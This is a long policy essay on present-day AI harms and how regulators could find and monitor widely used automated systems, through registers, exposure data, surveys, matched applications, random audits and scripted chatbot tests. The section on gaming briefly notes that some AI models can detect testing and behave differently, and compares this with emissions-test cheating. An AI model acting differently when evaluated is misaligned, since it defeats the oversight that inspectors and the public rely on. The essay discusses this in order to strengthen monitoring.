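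Some people who work on AI's present harms, such as bias, say that talk of extinction distracts from those harms. They could mean that the public stops caring about bias, that legislators run out of time for it, or that regulators move staff away from it.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) disputes one version of the argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. In this version, the talk distracts by increasing hype and investment in AI. The paper suggests a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT increased interest and investment, which in turn made people worry more about extinction. It also questions whether more investment would stop anyone from dealing with present harms. But it accepts that technology executives can cause a distraction when they resist regulation while promoting self-regulation.

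In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested how such narratives affect public opinion in three online experiments in 2024. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms such as bias, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the results. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing. In the second and third experiments, they also rated how likely various outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

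In the first and third experiments, headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, they raised the rating of AI's capability to cause immediate harm by 0.18 points. In the second, people who had read them rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for multiple tests. In the third and largest experiment, the rating was 0.11 points higher, a difference small enough to be chance. Participants in that experiment considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

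This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people forget about bias or job losses, but much weaker evidence about governments. Someone filling in a survey can give every risk a nine out of ten, but a regulator with 20 investigators has to divide them among the risks. The participants also read their headlines once, whereas a minister might see similar ones every day for months. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments don't show what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention.

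Most of the available evidence on policy and funding comes from 2023, when warnings of extinction first got wide coverage. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued that October, dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as the dangers of the most capable models. At the British government's AI Safety Summit a few days later, three of the four discussions about risks were related to catastrophe. The organisers explained that other international and national processes were already handling issues such as bias.

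Foundations kept funding work on AI's present harms. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year. That November ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms. They might have given more if nobody had mentioned extinction, and charitable grants don't pay for government inspectors. Still, the figures rule out the simplest version of the distraction argument, in which money immediately moves from one cause to the other. Narayanan, who used to make the argument, said in 2025 that it had been wrong and that campaigners on the two sides had often benefited from each other's work.

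In 2025 the British government decided that its AI institute would not focus on bias, which is the clearest sign of crowding out in a public body. Fear of catastrophe may have contributed, but so may a new government's wish to emphasise national security. Britain also has other regulators that deal with discrimination.

In 2026, fear of extinction may have drawn attention away from unsafe testing inside the laboratories. MacCarthy and Beier, who wanted policymakers to deal with the testing, complain that the summer's incidents set off a "distracting media frenzy" about extinction.

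Nobody seems to have compared the budgets or staff hours that regulators give to the two kinds of risk, before or after the Hugging Face break-in. The California attorney general's office would be a good place to start, because it can bring both discrimination cases and cases like its suit against OpenAI. Researchers could check whether the office spent fewer hours on discrimination once the OpenAI investigation began, and whether those hours had been steady beforehand.

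## How could monitoring reach widely used systems that draw little notice?

A regulator can't inspect a system it has never heard of, however many staff it assigns to everyday software. It has to find the systems, learn how many people each one affects, test some, and choose a few organisations for a full inspection. Governments and researchers have tried each step, but seldom all of them together.

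### Finding the systems

A public algorithm register is a list in which organisations describe the software they use to make or support decisions. The Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026) tracks the Dutch government's version, which grew from 1,034 descriptions in July 2025 to 1,421 in April 2026. By June, 513 organisations had joined.

We can't tell from a register's size how many systems are missing from it. For *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 government organisations which AI systems they were using or had used. They named 433, of which only 5%, about 22, were in the Dutch register. The omissions did not necessarily break any rule. Of the 433 systems, 167 were experiments, and DataGuidance's *Netherlands* notes that not every AI system has to be registered. But the auditors found that organisations have an incentive to classify their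 systems as low risk.

When the Dutch algorithm register had about 1,000 entries, more than half of municipalities and more than three-quarters of independent administrative bodies had registered nothing. Privacy-Web's *Algoritmeregistratie in Nederland moet beter* reports these findings from the Dutch data protection authority. In August 2025 the cabinet conceded that registration was still insufficient, according to Privacy-Web's *Kamerbrief met kabinetsreactie op rapportage AI en algoritmerisico's Nederland* (2025).

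Compulsory registration helps. Britain required it of central government in 2024, and the UK government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) reports that departments added 53 records over the next 12 months, for a total of 59. The total later reached 125, according to *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*, which says the government met its target of publishing a record for every relevant tool that departments had identified by March 2025. Outsiders can't see which tools departments failed to identify. Australia requires government agencies to publish statements about their use of AI, but according to Open Forum's *Agencies must embrace AI transparency*, agencies face no penalty for ignoring the rule and no central list shows which have complied.

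The Dutch auditors' method could partly solve this problem. Every year, an auditor could visit a random sample of agencies, list the systems in use and publish the share that appears in the register. Governments could also refuse to pay suppliers for unregistered software, which would give suppliers a reason to get it registered.

A register of automated systems can be useful even if no entry reveals any harm, because inspectors need a list to choose from. A common objection is that officials will describe harmful systems in harmless language. The Australian government, for example, could have registered Robodebt as a tool that compares reported income with tax records, and few readers would have worried. The most valuable details for choosing what to inspect are what the system decides, who supplied it and how many people it affected last year. The register needs to cover simple rules as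 well as machine learning, or it would omit Robodebt and MiDAS.

Few comparable lists exist for private companies. The EU's planned register of high-risk systems will be one, but its rules have been delayed. Elsewhere, a regulator could start by asking suppliers for their customer lists, since a few suppliers serve thousands of employers or landlords.

The other way to make a system known is to tell the people it affects. New York City's hiring law requires employers to notify applicants about automated screening tools, but the state comptroller found that applicants often don't know a tool is screening them. Even with a perfect notice, applicants wouldn't know whether their rejection was wrong. Robodebt's victims all received letters, and most couldn't tell that the calculation was unlawful. A notice would be more useful if it named the software, because a union or legal charity could then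 see that 50 people who came for help had all been assessed by the same system.

### Counting the people exposed

To estimate how much harm a system does, a regulator needs to know not only that it exists but also the number of exposures and the share that cause harm. Mengesha and colleagues note that exposure data are missing or private for most kinds of AI harm. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale, but doesn't specify how they should analyse the data they collect.

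Better data have made it possible to measure how often self-driving cars crash. Since 2021 the US road safety regulator has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles. Companies don't have to report total miles driven, but Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, publishes its own, so anyone can calculate its crash rate. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks at 7.1 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2024), Waymo's researchers calculated 0.6 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, compared with 2.8 for human drivers in the same areas.

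That result was based on only about four injury crashes, and the human rate was an estimate because people don't report every minor crash. Waymo has since driven much further, which allows more precise comparisons. More importantly, the number of crashes can grow while the rate per mile falls, and nobody can tell without knowing the mileage.

Organizations that use AI in lending, hiring or benefits could file a yearly form with four numbers: how many people the system assessed, how many it turned down, how many challenged the result and how many challenges succeeded. Suppose one lender assesses a million applicants and reverses 100 refusals, while another assesses 20,000 and reverses 200. The second lender has only twice as many reversals, but its rate is 100 times as high (1% against 0.01%). An inspector would want to visit the second lender first, but should also check whether the first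 makes it hard to appeal, since the number of successful challenges leaves out everyone who gave up or never knew they could object.

In *The AI Regulation Fight Is About Speed. It Should Be About Measurement* (Esmer and Ozel, 2026), two business-school academics call for a standardised and independently verified system for tracking harm from AI. Verification matters because a deployer can make its record look better by inflating the number of exposures. If a bank counts each of the 30 automated checks on a loan application as a separate decision, its error rate falls by 97%, though no borrower is better off. A regulator can prevent this by defining what counts as one exposure, such as one person's application.

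Neither the provider nor the deployer has all the data. A developer may not know what businesses do with its model, and an employer may know whom it rejected but not how the software scored them. This problem came up repeatedly at workshops that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI institute, held in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST as AI 800-4, combines what participants said with a review of 87 papers. It focuses on generative AI and lists the obstacles practitioners see, but doesn't measure how common each one is.

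When direct data don't exist, an analyst can sometimes combine other sources. For example, Mengesha and colleagues suggest estimating how many people encounter voice-cloning scams by combining census data on age with survey data on exposure to scams. If the plausible answers differ by a factor of more than 100, they recommend giving no estimate. The lack of an estimate would frustrate a regulator, but it would show which data legislators should make companies report.

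### Asking the public

Surveys can find victims who never complain. In fraud surveys sponsored by the Federal Trade Commission, for example, fewer than 3% of victims had gone to any government body. A regulator could add questions about automated decisions to an existing government survey, such as whether a computer system had refused the respondent something in the past year and whether anyone later corrected the decision.

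The sample size limits what such a survey can find. If a harm affects one adult in 1,000, a survey of 3,000 people will include about three victims, too few to compare cities or age groups. If it affects one in 20, the survey will include about 150. Surveys are therefore better at measuring exposure and common problems than rare injuries, and they can't count harms that people don't know about.

Social media offers a much larger but more biased sample. Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, collected 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 and used a language model to pick out about 575,000 that concerned harm from AI. They sorted these into 12 categories of harm and 47 narrower types. Some of the problems, such as particular kinds of privacy violation, tend to be missing from expert lists. Over the period, complaints grew about employers adopting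 AI tools too early, AI agents breaching privacy and the loss of discontinued AI companions.

About a tenth of the posts described harm, but that isn't the share of people harmed. The researchers chose the 1,000 forums where such posts were most common, and Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated. The posts also include fears about the future. The researchers checked 50 of the posts that the model had selected and found that 30% weren't about AI harm, although later steps were meant to remove such mistakes. Most of the researchers work at Google, which has an interest in how people classify these harms. The method also can't reveal a biased scoring model whose victims don't know they were scored. It is most useful for learning what to ask in a proper survey.

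### Matched applications

A regulator can look for hidden discrimination by submitting two applications that are alike except for one trait. The woman who exposed iTutorGroup did this when she applied twice with different birth dates. Kline, Rose and Walters used the method on a much larger scale in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), sending more than 83,000 invented applications to 108 large companies. Applicants with distinctively Black names were 2.1 percentage points less likely to hear back than those with distinctively white names. About a fifth of the companies accounted for nearly half of the replies lost to this gap, a finding that would help a regulator choose which companies to inspect.

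The study measured how companies behaved, whether software or recruiters were responsible. It needed so many applications because employers' replies vary for reasons unrelated to the applicant. If an employer replies to 25% of one group and 23% of the other, a tester needs about 7,300 applications from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. No single employer advertises enough jobs for a tester to send that many applications unnoticed.

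The test would take far less work if inspectors had access to the software. An inspector could give the supplier's tool the same CV with two birth dates and compare the scores immediately. If the tool is built on a language model, the inspector would have to run each CV several times, because the same input can produce different answers. Testing the software directly would also avoid wasting recruiters' time on people who don't exist, and would work for loans, where a fake application could be a crime.

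However, changing only the birth date can make a biased tool look fair. The tool may ignore the date but mark down people who left school in 1985 or list outdated software skills. If an inspector changes those details too, the applicant's real qualifications may also change, making it debatable whether a lower score is justified. Matched applications therefore detect crude rules well, but inspectors need results from real applicants to detect subtler ones.

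### Random samples of decisions

For decisions with a correct answer, inspectors can redo a random sample of past cases. Michigan's benefits agency eventually found that 85% of its computer-only fraud findings were wrong. An outside inspector who redid 20 of those cases in the system's first months would have found about 17 wrong, without needing a complaint, a newspaper story or any knowledge of how the software worked.

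The US Department of Labor already makes states re-examine random samples of unemployment claims, including denied ones. Those checks did not stop Michigan's false fraud accusations, so a regulator should sample the most damaging kind of decision separately, even if it is a small part of the agency's work.

Finding rarer errors takes more files, but the number hardly depends on the size of the system. The chance of finding at least one error in n randomly chosen decisions is

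1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

where r is the error rate. If 1% of decisions are wrong, 300 files give a 95% chance of finding at least one error. If 0.2% are wrong, it takes about 1,500. Those numbers are the same for a lender that makes 100,000 decisions a year and for one that makes 50 million. Sampling is therefore a bargain for heavily used systems, because the same work can reveal a problem that affects hundreds of times as many people.

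Monitoring is difficult mainly because many decisions have no agreed answer. Two officials can work out whether a claimant owes money, but no file shows who should have got a job. Rao and colleagues' review describes the lack of reliable correct answers as a barrier to monitoring in general. For hiring, inspectors can still compare how different groups fared, or check whether the tool gives similar people similar scores. Those methods can show that something needs explaining, but they don't produce a simple count of errors.

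### Scripted questions

Chatbots are easier to test than scoring systems because anyone can ask them questions. Several groups tested chatbots with questions about how to vote before the American midterm elections in November 2026. Election rules suit this method well because state governments publish the correct answers, and a wrong answer from a chatbot can make someone lose their vote.

*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) gives the most thorough account of the method. In June the researchers asked six chatbots 20 questions about each of ten states, in English and Spanish, and collected 2,400 answers. Fifteen of the 20 were ordinary voter questions, and five included a false or misleading claim. The team used official sources to write a full correct answer to each ordinary question before marking the chatbots' answers. A language model then flagged possible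 mistakes, and seven people did the final marking.

In English, 12% of answers to the ordinary questions were wrong or outdated, and another 16% left out information a voter could need. Meta's chatbot twice gave the wrong date for the election. All six chatbots did worse in Spanish, with 55% of answers accurate and complete, compared with 71% in English. Spanish speakers can't discover this gap from their own conversations, and most English speakers would never see it.

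Other tests found very different error rates. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a Forum AI test in which nearly 36% of answers about elections contained a factual error. The second round of States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) found no factual errors.

| Test | Date | Chatbots | Answers with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| States United, first round | September–October 2025 | ChatGPT, Google AI | 8.2% and 6.9% |
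| States United, second round | January–February 2026 | ChatGPT, Google AI | 0% |
| Forum AI, in Bloomberg Government | Published May 2026 | Four | Nearly 36% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues | June 2026 | Six | 12% wrong or outdated (English) |

The table can't establish a trend, because the questions, states, chatbots and standards all changed. De la Fuente and colleagues chose states with recent rule changes, lawsuits or controversies, where chatbots were most likely to be out of date. States United covered six states in its first round and three in its second. Some of the improvement may also come from a change in format. In early February, Google began answering many election questions with only a list of links, which contains no sentences that could be wrong. These links-only answers may also be less helpful, since none of them mentioned the state's official election site, compared with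 55.6% of Google's answers before the change.

A regulator would probably need to keep some questions fixed to measure trends and change others to find new problems. It should also weight the results by use. The 12% average counts each chatbot equally, but far more Americans use ChatGPT than DeepSeek. OpenAI's model gave accurate and complete English answers 89% of the time and DeepSeek's about 64%, so a typical voter probably got better answers than the average suggests.

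Testers don't always see what customers see. De la Fuente and colleagues tested five of the six chatbots through interfaces for software developers, which can lack the safeguards in the public apps. Testers can largely avoid this problem by using ordinary accounts, as the team did for Meta's chatbot, but this is slower, and companies may forbid automated questions.

Chatbots that make errors in a test may still add little harm if they replace equally unreliable websites. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that people who looked up political issues with a chatbot learned about as much as those who used a search engine. But that finding concerned political issues, and a person can become better informed about those and still get the voter registration deadline wrong.

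### Choosing by use

A regulator can rank organisations by expected harm if it has a list of systems, some exposure figures and some test results. One simple score multiplies the number of people affected by the estimated share harmed and the average loss. The workplace safety experiment suggests that even a rough prediction of harm can greatly improve on the usual way of choosing inspections.

A law can also use the number of users to decide which companies have extra duties. The EU's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online services, does this for platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The companies that run them must assess the risks their services create, pay for a yearly independent audit and give approved researchers access to data. Online platforms must publish their user numbers every six months, so officials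 can identify widely used ones even if there has been no scandal.

A threshold based on user numbers picks out different companies from one based on training compute. A company that trains an enormous model for its own research would exceed a compute threshold even if it had no outside users. A social network with a simple recommendation formula could exceed 45 million users without training a large model. Some companies exceed both thresholds. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2025.

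Compute thresholds may also become a worse guide to what AI can do. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, explain that a small model can sometimes match a larger one if it gets more computing power while answering. Businesses can also add tools and instructions that the model's developer never tested. Wide use creates further risks that no test of a single conversation would reveal, such as the combined effect of thousands of companies relying on one model. Goemans and colleagues still support examining the most capable models, but they want governments to examine the products, companies and cloud services around them as well.

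Counting users is the wrong measure for many hidden systems. A screening company may have 500 employers as users and 20 million applicants who never open its software. A law meant to reach such a company would have to count the people the company assesses. The threshold would also have to be much lower than 45 million for serious decisions. Robodebt raised illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, less than 1% of 45 million. The law could set different thresholds by severity, perhaps 10,000 people a year for benefits and a million for personalised prices. Companies might split a service to stay below a threshold, so the law should combine the counts for systems that share an owner and perform the same task.

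### A plan for 100 audits

Suppose a regulator oversees 5,000 organisations that use software for hiring, lending or renting, and can audit 100 of them a year. If it sends every auditor to the organisations with the most complaints or the highest predicted harm, it will learn nothing about the rest. Its predictions may then stay wrong for years, because no auditor visits the places that would contradict them. A possible division, with invented results, is:

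| How the regulator chooses | Audits | Audits that find a serious problem |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints, tips and failed tests | 40 | 20 |
| Most people affected | 30 | 6 |
| At random from the rest | 30 | 3 |

The random audits found serious problems in three of 30 organisations, which suggests that about 10% of the organisations the regulator normally ignores, or nearly 500, have one. The estimate is very rough, since three in 30 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 27%, but even the low end would mean about 100 organisations that complaints had not revealed. If the regulator had used those 30 audits on places with known problems, and half had again found something, it would have had 12 more cases but no estimate of how many it was missing elsewhere.

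If all 30 random audits had come back clean, the regulator still couldn't conclude that the sector was safe. The same formula that applies to decisions gives the chance of finding at least one offender among a random group of organisations:

| Random audits | Chance of finding one if 5% have a serious problem | Share with a problem that gives a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 26% |
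| 30 | 79% | 10% |
| 60 | 95% | 5% |
| 100 | 99% | 3% |

With 30 audits, the regulator would probably catch a problem that affects one organisation in ten, but would miss one that affects one in 100 about three-quarters of the time. It could combine several years of audits to detect rarer problems, as long as the software hadn't changed much in the meantime. These figures assume that auditors recognise the problem whenever they visit an affected organisation. New York City's experience with bias audits suggests they could realistically fail to. If they miss the problem half the time, 30 visits are only about as effective as 15 visits by auditors who always recognise it.

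The regulator should draw the random group from a list of all the lenders, landlords and employers it oversees, using business or tax records. An AI register would leave out organisations that had failed to register, which may have the most to hide. The regulator will waste some visits on companies that use no relevant software. A short questionnaire beforehand would reduce the waste, and auditors could visit a few of the companies that answered "none" to check their answers.

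The split between the three groups should change with the results. If the random audits find almost as many problems as the targeted ones, the regulator's predictions are poor, and it should audit more systems at random until they improve. If the random audits find nothing for several years, the regulator could cut that group to ten or so. It shouldn't eliminate the group, because companies would then know they could avoid inspection by avoiding complaints.

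### Privacy and small companies

Monitoring requires data about the people it is meant to protect. To check a hiring tool for bias, an auditor may need applicants' ages and races, which employers often don't collect. To check a chatbot, someone may have to read conversations about illness or suicide. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that even records without names can identify a person through the times and details of what they did. Removing more detail protects people better but makes problems that affect small groups harder to find. The Claude study used a privacy-preserving tool, but Anthropic ran it on its own product. An outside regulator would have to trust the company's tool or get access to some of the conversations.

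Most of the proposals here need less data than that. A yearly return contains only totals, and scripted questions involve no real users. For samples of real decisions, auditors could work inside the organisation and take away only the results. The current alternative is also intrusive, because victims often have to disclose their own records in a lawsuit to get a system examined.

Cost is a bigger problem for small deployers. If an audit costs $20,000, auditing all 5,000 organisations every year would cost $100 million, and a company that hires three people a year might reasonably stop using the software. The plan above would cost $2 million, and a company in the random group would have a less than 1% chance of being chosen each year. The regulator could pay for the random audits itself, since these companies have done nothing to suggest fault.

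Regulators can also move much of the work to suppliers. If 2,000 employers use the same screening tool, its provider can test it once and share the results. But employers' choices still matter. In the Workday case, the company says many employers never switched on the disputed features. Regulators could therefore require a small employer to record only which features it uses and how many people it assesses, and leave the statistics to the provider.

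### Gaming and missing powers

Companies may learn to do well on the tests without treating people better. Rao and colleagues report that workshop participants raised Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become unreliable once people have a reason to manipulate it. If a regulator judged insurers by how many appeals succeeded, an insurer could improve its score by making it harder to appeal. Some AI models can also detect that they are being tested and might behave differently. Car makers once programmed engines to run cleanly only during emissions tests, and an engineer could presumably program a hiring tool in a similar way.

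Testers can make their measures harder to manipulate by using several at once and keeping some questions secret. They can also compare test results with samples of real decisions, because a company would find it hard to manipulate both in the same way. If a tool treats invented applicants equally but rejects twice as many real applicants over 50 as younger ones, an inspector should find out why. The difference may have an innocent cause, such as the mix of jobs that older people applied for.

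The workshops' participants also worried that companies get little benefit from sharing information about incidents, and that organisations struggle to hire people who understand the systems. A regulator can't easily fix the shortage of experts. It can make sharing compulsory only if it has the legal power, and many of these proposals require powers that regulators lack. Regulators need to be able to demand records before anyone has complained, test products without breaking the company's terms of use, and penalise organisations that refuse. The Federal Trade Commission already has some of these powers, as its 2024 orders on individual pricing showed, but other regulators can only ask organisations to cooperate.

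Businesses will object to inspections without any sign of wrongdoing, and in the United States the objection has some legal force. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled that a business could make a workplace safety inspector get a warrant. But it also said the inspector could get one without evidence of a violation, by showing that the business was chosen under a general plan based on neutral criteria. Courts might treat demands for data or source code differently from inspections of physical workplaces. Still, inspections under a published plan that selects some companies by size and others at random would be easier to defend than inspections prompted by bad press.
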